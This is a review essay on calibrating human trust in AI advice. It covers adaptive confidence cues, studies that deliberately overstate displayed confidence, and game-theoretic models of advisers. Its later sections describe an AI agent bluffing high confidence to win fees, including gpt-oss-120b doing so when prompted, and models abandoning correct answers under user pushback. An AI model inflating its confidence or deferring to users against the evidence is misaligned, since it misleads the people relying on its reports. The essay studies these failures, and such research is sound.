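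Trust in this model is almost the same as agreement. In the high-trust state, people accept the recommendation 98% of the time, and in the low-trust state they reject it more than 99% of the time. By Lee and See's definitions, this is closer to reliance. Such models may also need refitting for each new setting. Akash and colleagues estimated that 87% of people began with high trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), which used data from 16 people, estimated a 94% chance of starting with low trust, possibly because the robot had failed several times during practice.

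Software can also decide when to show a cue. In Fukuchi and Yamada's (2023) *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, participants saw 60 images of distorted characters and either typed the characters in each one or handed the image to an AI. The software used each person's history to predict how likely they were to hand over the next image with and without seeing the AI's confidence. It compared both predictions with the AI's chance of success and left the confidence out when it would make little difference. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of reading an image. If the person would hand it over 85% of the time without the cue and 92% with it, the cue narrows the gap between their reliance and the AI's chance of success only from five points to two, so the software can omit it. If they would hand the image over only 40% of the time without the cue, the software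 shows the cue.

The 52 people who used this system decided about as well when the software omitted more cues. Decisions got worse in an earlier group, for whom the researchers omitted cues at random.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested explanations that adapt to the user's trust, both on lay people answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing artificial patient cases. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

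Supporting explanations reduced wrongful rejections by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and reasons for doubt reduced wrongful acceptances by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Both also made decisions more accurate. Showing explanations all the time helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also reduced wrongful acceptances, but a message that the AI was thinking, shown while it did no extra work, had little effect.

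These comparisons have a weakness: explanations can themselves change trust, so the moments of low trust in a group that saw them may differ from those in a group that did not. A practical limitation is that the system relied on people reporting their trust after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour alone, they could not reliably identify when it was high or low.

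Another proposal is to adjust people's confidence in themselves. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates that this could improve team performance by up to about 50%, assuming the adjustment succeeds. Evidence from ordinary use is also scarce. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust and found no field studies. Their search ended in November 2022.

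### Adjusting the user and the model together

*CRiDiT*, the testbed that tracks the gap between estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness, responds to both too much trust and too little. If a user's trust is too high by more than the threshold, a chatbot displays a warning that begins "Please verify the output carefully." If it is too low, the chatbot reassures the user that the system performs well in general. The design also includes extra prompts instructing the language model to explain its uncertainty and limits when the user trusts too much, and to correct a flaw or explain more when the user trusts too little.

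Because these prompts change the answers, their quality depends on how much the user trusts the system. If the same flaw appears in two users' answers, under this design the distrustful user should get a correction and the overtrusting user only an explanation of the model's limits, even though the overtrusting user is more likely to accept the flawed answer.

Fifteen people tried the chatbot on hiring, financial or legal tasks, completing 144 steps in total. A hidden human observer issued the prompts and supplied the evidence about the model's trustworthiness. The starting estimate of trustworthiness was 0.925, the model's score on a general benchmark, while users' starting trust averaged 0.658. The thresholds were between 0.06 and 0.08, so the software classified all 15 people as trusting too little before the chatbot answered anything.

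The warning alone left estimated trust unchanged on 21 of the 26 steps where users trusted too much. Corrections narrowed the gap between estimated trust and trustworthiness on all six overtrust steps where the observer used them, but mainly because the software raises its estimate of trustworthiness whenever the observer records a correction. The trial therefore tests the software, as it was intended to, more than it tests a way of calibrating people's trust.

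### Overstating confidence to improve decisions

A display can improve people's decisions without being accurate. Fukuchi and Yamada had an estimate of the AI's actual chance of success, but they showed people its raw confidence instead because people in a pilot study had matched their reliance to the AI better when they saw that. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, went further and distorted confidence on purpose.

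Participants answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four topics: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then move their own marker. The researchers used the average of earlier participants' answers as a stand-in for an AI's advice. The confidence shown with the advice roughly matched its accuracy. People changed their response only about half the time.

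Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of how people use advice, then searched for the display of confidence that would lead to the best final answers. If $A$ is the log odds that the advice gives to one of the two answers, the displayed probability of that answer is

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ stretches the confidence and $\beta$ adds a fixed amount to it. The formula never changes which answer the advice favours. If both were 1, a confidence of 60% would appear as 80%, and 90% as 96%.

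The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to see either the original advice or the overstated version. In the United States, overstatement improved accuracy on nearly all topics. In Britain, where they tested two topics with 50 people each, overstatement raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings, 1.7 points for cities and 5.2 points overall. With both countries combined, the improvement was statistically significant.

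The advice was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities, while people without advice were right on 64% and 71%. Almost anything that made people follow the advice more often would therefore have helped. If the advice had been worse than people's own judgement, the same distortion would probably have done harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and write that it is not yet suitable for practical use.

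The researchers also gave no feedback on individual questions and did not study how people adapt over time. Since everyone saw the same fixed distortion, people with feedback could probably learn to discount it, as Li and Steyvers' participants did with an overconfident AI. To restore the benefit, a designer would then have to exaggerate more. If each round added one unit of log odds, then after three rounds 60% would appear as 97% and 90% as 99%, and readers could hardly tell strong advice from weak. The researchers suggest that a good enough model of an individual could correct for that person's biases. In that case, "80%" could mean 60% for one reader and 75% for another.

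### What the reader's trust should match

If a designer adjusts displayed confidence to suit the reader, it is no longer clear what the reader's trust should match. When the display shows 80% for advice that is right 60% of the time, a reader who accepts that figure trusts the advice too much, as the designer intended. If the reader works out the real figure, their trust is better calibrated, but the adjustment meant to help them no longer works. Similarly, a fuel gauge that reads empty with five litres left helps prevent breakdowns only while the driver doesn't know about the remaining fuel.

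For the designers, the right level of trust is whatever leads the person and the machine to the best joint performance. Vodrahalli and colleagues argue for optimising the combined system instead of the AI alone, and Chen and colleagues have their robot maximise the team's score. This is reasonable if everyone agrees on what counts as a good result and the designer can predict how people will respond.

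Even then, adjusting the displayed number causes problems, because the number is useful only for the decision the designer had in mind. A doctor who sees 80% might repeat it to a patient or skip a further test, and both would be mistakes if the real figure were 60%. The doctor also loses a way to detect faults. If "80%" diagnoses turn out to be right only 60% of the time, the cause could be a helpful adjustment or a broken system. Wrong predictions about the reader can also make results worse. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, the robot that expected a person to do the opposite of what it recommended scored 98 points worse with a person who merely ignored it. And if the designer's interests differ from the operator's, the designer can use the same methods for their own benefit.

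*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) offers a way to adapt an AI's stated confidence to the person using it while keeping that confidence honest. It proves that calibrated confidence can, in some situations, leave a rational person unable to make the best decisions, and it proposes aligning the AI's confidence with the person's confidence in their own judgement. One way to do this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for cases where the person is confident and cases where they are unsure. Suppose a system's "70%" diagnoses are right 90% of the time when the doctor is unsure and 50% of the time when the doctor is confident. If these cases are equally common, the figure is calibrated on average. A multicalibrated system would instead display 90% when the doctor is unsure and 50% when the doctor is confident. The doctor's trust would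 again have a clear target, since each figure would match the system's accuracy in the cases where it appeared.

Experiments give this proposal some support. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), about 400 people played a card game in which they guessed a card's colour with an AI's help. The researchers varied how closely the AI's confidence aligned with the players' by changing which cards the players saw, and found that this alignment influenced how useful the AI was. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that people can learn the best way to use an AI more efficiently if its confidence is perfectly aligned with theirs. Data from two studies with people suggest that imperfect alignment can help too.

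Alignment still depends on how the doctor behaves. If the doctor becomes more confident after months of working with the system, some cases that once made them unsure no longer will. The 90% and 50% figures will then describe a different mix of cases, so the designer will have to estimate them again.

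## Systems that gain from being relied on

A company that charges for each task its software takes on earns more when customers rely on the software more, even if it often fails. Designers of trust-aware robots, by contrast, mostly wanted the person and the machine to do well together. Theory predicts that a system rewarded for being relied on will overstate its confidence, by an amount that depends on how much its users trust it. Economists worked out much of this theory for human advisers.

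### Advice from an interested party

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and a receiver who acts on the sender's report, when the two want somewhat different actions. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, reports are more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

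Suppose a builder inspects a roof that needs between 0 and 100 hours of work, with every amount equally likely. The owner wants exactly that amount done, the builder wants 10 hours more, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the hours ordered and the hours it wants. If the owner believed exact figures, the builder would add 10 hours to each. But the builder can credibly say whether the job is small (under 30 hours) or large. The owner then orders 15 hours for a small job and 65 for a large one. For a 30-hour job the builder would like 40 hours, which is 25 away from both orders, so the builder has no reason to call a smaller job large or a larger one small. A builder who wanted at least 25 extra hours could not credibly report anything about the job's size.

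An adviser who earns a fee whenever the client says yes is worse still, because this adviser wants the client to say yes whatever the truth is. In a single meeting between strangers, such advice would be worthless. It can be useful if the client thinks the adviser may be honest, or if the two will meet again.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how an adviser builds a reputation over repeated meetings. People become credible by being reliably accurate or useful, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting their reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual pattern as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust. If an adviser earns 1 for each round of good advice and can earn 5 once by betraying the client, the adviser earns the most from a client who keeps trusting by behaving well until the last round and then betraying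 them. The client's record of the adviser therefore looks best just before the betrayal, and counting successes, as in Guo and Yang's model of trust, would give no warning.

A reputation can also do harm when the adviser and the client want the same thing. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models an adviser whose concern to look good destroys all the value of the relationship. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) sets out its central example, a car mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made but not whether the cars needed them. A good mechanic wants what the customers want, but customers suspect that the mechanic may be a bad one who replaces every engine.

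Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a customer, the wrong one costs 2, and customers start with a 10% suspicion that the mechanic is bad. They will keep coming while that suspicion is below two thirds. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, since a bad mechanic replaces every engine and a good one replaces only half. After four replacements in a row the suspicion is 64%, and a fifth would drive customers away. If the next car really needs an engine, a good mechanic can save the business by giving it a tune-up instead, which shows customers that the mechanic isn't bad. Customers can predict this, so they already stay away after the fourth replacement. A good mechanic therefore has the same reason to avoid the fourth replacement, and the reasoning works back to the first, so a patient mechanic ends up with almost nothing.

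Ely and colleagues trace this result to two features. Customers who stay away never see what the mechanic would have done, and any behaviour good enough to attract customers will sometimes look bad. The result does not hold if customers believe the mechanic is likely enough to be committed to honesty. Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss can be avoided when customers, too, have long-run goals.

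### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, apply these ideas to an AI agent that reports how confident it is before a user decides whether to hand over a task. The agent receives its fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. A user who does the task alone always succeeds but has to spend effort. If success is worth $r$, the user's own effort costs $e$ and the agent's fee is $c$, the user should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above

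$$\rho^* = 1-\frac{e-c}{r}$$

For example, suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task alone takes effort worth 4, and the agent's fee is 1. Doing the task alone leaves the user with 6. Delegating leaves 9 if the agent succeeds and −1 if it fails, so delegating is better when the agent's chance of success is above 0.7.

Tasks are either easy or hard for the agent, and only the agent knows which. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and 60% of tasks are easy. Before each decision, it reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent reports high confidence only on easy tasks. A strategic agent reports whichever level earns it the most in fees. The user does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic.

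If every agent were honest, a confident report would mean a 90% chance of success. Now suppose that strategic agents report high confidence on every task, and let $h$ be the share of agents that are honest. A confident report then means a chance of

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.9+0.4(1-h)\times 0.3}{0.6+0.4(1-h)}$$

This is 0.75 if half of agents are honest, so the user should still delegate. If only a tenth are honest, it is 0.675, and the user should do the task alone. The two options are equally good when a quarter are honest. Arghal and colleagues express the same condition as a trust index, which is the odds that a confident report comes from an easy task when every strategic agent inflates. With these numbers, the odds must be at least 2 to 1 for the user to delegate. They are 3 to 1 when half of agents are honest and 1.67 to 1 when a tenth are.

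The user is also unsure of the agent's ability, meaning how many tasks it finds easy, and a single success can make the user more confident that the agent is able but less confident that it is honest. Suppose that able agents find 80% of tasks easy, less able ones find 40% easy, and strategic agents always report high confidence. If the user starts out 50% sure that the agent is able and 50% sure that it is honest, a success after a confident report should raise the first figure to 62.5% and lower the second to 45%. The belief in honesty falls because strategic agents make more confident reports than honest ones, and so have more of the confident successes. A failure after a confident report should lower both beliefs, to 37.5% for ability and 15% for honesty.

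In the Confidence Game, as with Lee and See's pump controller, users see how the agent performs only after delegating. Unlike the pump controller, the agent can influence whether users see its performance, because most users do the task themselves after a low report.

### Why honesty unravels

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round of a two-round game. In the last round, the agent has no future fees to protect, so it will report high confidence if doing so wins the task.

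Suppose that users expected every agent to report honestly in the first round. They would assume that every confident report came from an easy task, and that one in ten of those tasks would fail whichever kind of agent attempted it. They would therefore blame a failure on bad luck and keep the same opinion of the agent. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and fail 70% of the time without losing any trust. If it honestly reported low confidence, it would lose the fee and reveal that it had found the task hard, which would lower the user's estimate of its ability.

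The first-round result depends on an assumption about which equilibrium the two sides reach. The last round can have several equilibria, and Arghal and colleagues exclude any that is worse for both sides than another. This rules out equilibria in which the user refuses every task even though accepting confident reports would benefit both sides. They show that without this restriction, the agent can still report honestly in the first round. In their example, the user refuses everything in the second round if the agent's first report was confident but not if it was unsure. The agent then earns one fee from a confident report but loses another of equal value, so it has no reason to prefer either report. The restriction is reasonable if users eventually find the arrangement that suits them, but research on disuse shows that people can keep refusing systems that would help them.

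### Full and partial inflation

A strategic agent bluffs when it claims high confidence on a hard task. How often it bluffs depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. For simplicity, suppose that every agent finds 60% of tasks easy and that the user is unsure only about whether the agent is honest. In the last round, the user will then accept a confident report if they think there is at least a 25% chance that the agent is honest.

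If that belief starts at 80%, the agent has what Arghal and colleagues call a robust reputation. Even if strategic agents always bluff, one failure lowers the belief only to 41%, so the user will still delegate in the next round. A strategic agent therefore bluffs on every hard task, however much it values future fees.

If the belief starts at 50%, the reputation is fragile, because under constant bluffing one failure would lower it to 15% and lose the agent the next fee. A bluff fails 70% of the time, so constant bluffing is worthwhile only if the current fee is worth more than 70% of the next one. An agent that values the future more will bluff less, but it cannot stop altogether, because users would then attribute failures to bad luck and a bluff would no longer put the next fee at risk. In equilibrium it bluffs on 43% of hard tasks. One failure then lowers users' belief to exactly 25%,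 where they are indifferent and forgive the agent some of the time. If the current fee is worth 35% of the next one, they forgive half of failures. Measured in units of the next fee, a bluff is then worth 0.35 now, plus 0.3 for the chance that it succeeds and 0.35 for the chance that it fails and is forgiven. The total is 1, the same as for an honest low report, which guarantees the next fee.

Between 25% and 29%, bluffing puts the agent's reputation at risk. If the agent bluffed on every hard task, the user would stop trusting it even after a success, because confident reports are more typical of strategic agents. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

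The table gives the first-round equilibrium for an agent that values the current fee at less than 70% of the next:

| Share of agents that are honest | Hard tasks on which strategic agents bluff | Success rate after a confident report | Belief in honesty after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 85% | 25% |
| 50% | 43% | 82.5% | 25% |
| 60% | 75% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 100% | 83% | 41% |

As the share of honest agents rises from 40% to 60%, confident reports become less reliable. There are fewer strategic agents, but each can bluff more often because users are more trusting. In the Confidence Game, this decline in reliability follows from the agent's interest in being hired, whereas in the invoice example it was an assumption that labels would get worse as the operator relaxed. A user who knows the figures in the table is perfectly calibrated throughout.

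A two-round model makes a reputation look safer than it would be in a longer relationship. An agent whose reputation starts at 80% can survive one failure, but if it always bluffs, a second failure would lower its reputation to 11%. With many rounds left, the agent would have a reason to bluff less from the start. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can represent all later rounds, since the agent always weighs the current fee against its future reputation. This argument supports the general trade-off better than it supports the exact boundaries between robust, fragile and exposed reputations.

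### Why an agent might understate its confidence

A strategic agent might also report low confidence on an easy task. This can benefit the agent only if users treat a low report at least as favourably as a high one, which means reversing the reports' usual meaning. Honest agents make this reversal difficult because they always report high confidence on easy tasks and low confidence on hard ones. Strategic agents can bring it about only if they outnumber the honest ones.

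If a fifth of agents are honest, and the strategic ones report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on half of the hard ones, then 67% of low reports come from easy tasks, compared with 43% of high reports. A user would then do better to delegate after a low report than after a high one. Arghal and colleagues prove that equilibria with under-reporting, where agents report low confidence on easy tasks, exist for some payoffs and beliefs, but only when users think fewer than half of agents are honest. In all of these equilibria, the agent also reports high confidence on some hard tasks. Under-reporting is therefore unlikely to be the main danger from a system that people broadly trust.

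### Tests with a language model

Arghal and colleagues tested how a real model would play by putting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in the agent's position. Before each task, they told the model whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%, so any misreport could not come from misjudging its own ability. The user would gain from delegating if the chance was above 60%. They created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability, and how much the agent should value the current fee. They collected 20 answers for each kind of task in each situation.

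The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it would probably complete. Its bluffing rate was at least half in 75 of the 100 situations and reached 90% in the most extreme. In the situations where the user would accept a confident report even if all strategic agents inflated, the average rates were:

| Agent's reputation | Weight on the current fee | Model's bluffing rate | Predicted rate |
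|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 5% to 45% | 59% | 100% |
| Robust | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| Fragile | 5% to 45% | 56% | 57% |
| Fragile | 65% | 69% | 100% |

The third row matches the theory less well than it seems. The predicted rates behind that average range from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rates stayed between 52% and 62%. The model bluffed more once the current fee carried enough weight. The theory predicts this for fragile reputations, but the model did the same with robust ones, where the weight should make no difference.

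Before choosing a report, the model had to estimate the payoff from each option. When the estimates differed, it chose the option with the higher one 95% of the time. But the estimates were too pessimistic. They implied a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a confident report in situations where delegation was certain. With a robust reputation, the next fee was also certain on hard tasks, but the model valued it at only 44% of its full amount. When Arghal and colleagues put the model's estimates of the next round into the theory's decision rule, the rule reproduced the unexpected rise for robust reputations. If these misjudgements limited the model's bluffing, a model that predicted the user's behaviour more accurately might bluff more.

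The main weakness of this test is that the prompt supplied the incentive. It described the model as a strategic agent whose reports need not be true, and instructed it to maximise its fees. The test therefore shows that the model can inflate its confidence for gain, but not that it would do so without these instructions. It also doesn't address whether training gives deployed models a similar incentive. The bluffing rate varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions, and was lowest in the version that required the model to work out its expected payoffs.

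In a second test the model had to judge its own chances. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once with a plain request for an answer and a confidence, and once as the agent in the first round of the game:

| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
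| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.9 or more | 87% | 74% |

The overconfidence gap doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from the model getting more questions wrong in the game. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why. Accuracy still fell when they shortened the game prompt, removed the limit on length, or removed the instruction to reason.

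Other results are a clearer sign of inflation. On questions where the model's plain confidence was below 0.6, its confidence in the game was 0.6 or higher 65% of the time. More than half of its reports in the game were exactly 1. A user could therefore learn less from the number, whatever caused the extra mistakes. A version of the game that paid for accurate reports would help show how much of this change came from the fee and how much from the game's long, unusual instructions.

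### What the user loses

Even a user who knows exactly how strategic agents behave can lose most of the benefit of delegating. In the example with a reward of 10, a user who does everything alone earns 6 per task. If all agents reported honestly, the user would delegate the easy tasks and average 7.2, a gain of 1.2. If half of agents are honest and the rest always report high confidence, the average falls to 6.4. The user knows that a confident report means a 75% chance of success and is right to delegate, but can't tell an easy task from a hard one reported with high confidence, and so loses two thirds of the possible gain.

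If only a tenth of agents are honest, knowing how they behave does help. A naive user who believes every report averages 5.76 per task, while a wary user refuses to delegate and earns 6 by working alone. The wary user does better by 0.24 per task, but both users miss the gain of 1.2 that honest reports would have provided.

Arghal and colleagues made the same comparison with the bluffing rates they had measured in the language model. On average, a naive user would lose 68% of the gain that honest agents would provide. A user who knew how the agent reported and responded in the best way would still lose about 48% of the gain, or 71% of the naive user's loss. This unrecoverable share rises from 59% when a tenth of agents are honest to 95% when nine tenths are, because accepting a confident report is usually right when most agents are honest, so suspicion recovers little of the loss.

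More capable agents reduce a naive user's losses but don't eliminate them. If every agent were strategic and none were able, a naive user would lose 562% of the possible gain and end up far worse off than without an agent. If all were able, the loss would be 36%. The naive user does better with the agent than without it once about 64% of agents are able. Above 73%, the naive user even does better than a user who knows how strategic agents report but underestimates how many are able, because after a failure that user stops delegating to agents that are usually worth hiring.

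The 68% figure depends partly on an assumption. Arghal and colleagues measured the model's reports only in the first round, and assumed that strategic agents would bluff on every hard task in the second. About two thirds of the naive user's loss comes from the second round. Their data suggest that the model would have bluffed less, since it bluffed on only 72% of hard tasks in first-round situations where the theory predicted 100%. They also took the rates from an agent that was told it was able and applied them to less able agents, which bluffed 11 points less often in a smaller test. On the other hand, of the six prompts they tried, the one behind this figure produced the reports that harmed the user least, and the most harmful reports would have lost the user 85%.

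No people took part in these experiments. The wary user is a calculation that applies probability theory without error, whereas Biswas and colleagues' participants adjusted their beliefs about an AI only about half as far as they should have, so real users may recover less than the calculation allows. But they could also do better in ways that the game excludes. The game's user considers only the current task and never delegates just to learn how good the agent is, although Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that a user who looked ahead would experiment. The game's user also cannot judge a task's difficulty, inspect the work before accepting it or change what the agent is rewarded for. A user whose only evidence is the agent's report and its past results cannot recover the 71%, but someone who could recognise even some of the hard tasks could do those themselves and recover part of it.

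## Whether language models' reports shift with their users

The language model in the Confidence Game inflated its confidence when instructed to maximise its fees. People who use a chatbot for work or advice don't normally give it such instructions, but its reports can still shift with their responses. They can shift within a conversation, when a user doubts or contradicts an answer, or between versions, when a developer trains the next model on what people approved of. Neither requires the model to intend anything, just as the imagined steering software needed only a count of the driver's corrections.

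### Changes of answer under pushback

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even when the users are wrong. Older models easily changed their answers when challenged. In 2023, Laban and colleagues asked ten models only "Are you sure?", and the models changed 46% of their answers on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

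Newer models' answers can shift much less. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice exam questions twice, once plainly and once with a supposed expert, such as a physician, confidently endorsing a wrong option. GPT-4, released in 2023, chose the expert's option 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. GPT-5 chose it 4% of the time. Even 4% may overstate the expert's influence. A model that ignored the expert but got 12% of questions wrong would pick the expert's option about 4% of the time by chance, if its errors were spread evenly over three wrong options.

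These rates determine how much a user can learn from a model's agreement. Suppose someone is 50% sure of a claim, tells the model it is true, and the model agrees. GPT-4 would agree with 80% of false claims, so even if it agreed with every true one, its agreement should raise the person's confidence only to 56%. By the same calculation, agreement from GPT-5 could raise it to 96%.

Recent models still change their answers under pressure from users in some settings. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models inside software that turns them into agents. Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, and a false claim from the user changed between 15% and 34%.

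Changing an answer can also improve it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) told four small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted the right answers they abandoned and the wrong ones they corrected. The result depended on how much the model could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%, and its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.7%.

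The change in accuracy follows from three numbers:

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy before the challenge, $c$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ is the share of right answers it abandons. Challenging every answer raises accuracy if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with full replies. If the same model were right 90% of the time and $c$ and $k$ stayed the same, challenging every answer would lower its accuracy by about 8 points.

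Accuracy therefore depends on the user's trust, a form of response-dependence that here benefits a user who checks. A user who trusts Qwen3-4B and accepts its first answers gets 66% right, while a sceptic who challenges every answer and accepts the results gets almost 72%. The sceptic also learns which answers deserve more trust, since Lee's rates imply that at least 75% of the answers the model kept were right, but at most 62% of those it changed.

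Challenging a model without supplying an answer is less useful for short factual questions. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effects of what a user does, such as asking again or objecting, from the effects of any answer the user supplies. Asking again almost never turned a wrong answer into a right one. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once, further requests corrected two, while stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. Objecting without offering an alternative could still make a model abandon right answers. Tran's results are compatible with Lee's, because Tran's messages asked for brief answers, and short replies also prevented most corrections in Lee's experiment. A model may also be unable to work out a fact it never learned, however long its reply.

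The models that Lee and Tran tested are far smaller than the ones most people use. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They replayed the same question and answer with and without one line of pushback, so that they could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On 240 short moral stories, the models' answers changed by very different amounts depending on whether the user stated the opposite view or only questioned the answer. The table shows the additional share of answers that changed, in percentage points:

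| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model's rank on one kind of pushback barely predicted its rank on the other. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers under either. Effects were about 40 points larger on stories where the model's answers varied between attempts, but models sometimes changed consistent answers too. For example, Sonnet 5 answered in all 21 attempts that it was acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, then reversed this after one line of disagreement.

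Moral stories have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic. Under pushback, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% for most kinds of polite pushback, and at least 85% of those replies ended on the correct side. When Haiku 4.5 met a fairly confident opposing opinion and showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. It also abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A user who saw only that both models changed their answers would not know that Sonnet was correcting itself and Haiku was giving in. Nine of the eleven models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so these figures may not hold for the same models when they reason at length.

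In these experiments, the model's report depends on the person in the conversation. One could argue that the model still follows a fixed rule, as a defender of the classic account might argue about Volkswagen's cars. Its parameters do not change during a chat, so a user could learn how it reacts and allow for that. But the rule differs between models, between moral questions and arithmetic, and according to whether the user objects or states a view, and it may change in a new version of the model. Asking for the model's answer before revealing one's own is a more practical precaution.

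### Changes in confidence

Experiments on confidence mostly measure the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, which users rarely see. Celebi and colleagues found that when an expert made a false claim, the probability GPT-4 assigned to the correct option fell by 51 percentage points on average, while the probability it assigned to the expert's option rose by 69. They note that GPT-4 often defended the wrong answer with considerable certainty. Someone who used these probabilities to find doubtful answers would therefore miss many of the errors the user had caused.

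In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues compared such shifts with those implied by probability theory. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which was fictitious. Gemma's confidence in its first answer moved, on average, 2.6 times as far as it should have when the advice disagreed with that answer, and 1.1 times as far when the advice agreed.

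For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would take it to about 36%, so it would switch. These ratios come from trials in which the researchers hid Gemma's first answer from it. When Gemma could see that answer, it was more confident in it and changed it less often, but still gave too much weight to disagreement. The researchers presented the advice as coming from a model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user's disagreement has the same effect.

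Tran measured the confidence that models state in words or numbers, which is what a user reads. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, both when the user just asked again and accuracy stayed the same, and when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose. A user who stops after the first reply therefore sees a higher figure than one who asks again, even if the answer is the same. The fall improved the model's confidence calibration, as one would expect if the figures had started too high. If a model states 95% for answers that are right 60% of the time, dropping to 80% brings its stated confidence closer to its accuracy but doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

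In Tran's experiment, stated confidence depended mostly on the number of turns and not on the evidence the user gave. The model may have been responding to its own earlier replies. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to isolate this effect by asking follow-up questions that express neither agreement nor disagreement. Such drift would not be a response to the user's trust, although a user who asks more questions would see more of it. The evidence on stated confidence is also limited, because Tran observed the fall mainly in one small model.

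### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually through a second model that predicts their ratings. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them or are persuasive, as well as to accurate ones, training can reward all of these qualities. Celebi and colleagues describe an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 comparisons between answers, in which matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be preferred. In the 2026 user study *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people gave a strongly sycophantic chatbot 4.47 out of 5 for respect, and gave 3.66 to one that the researchers had made objective.

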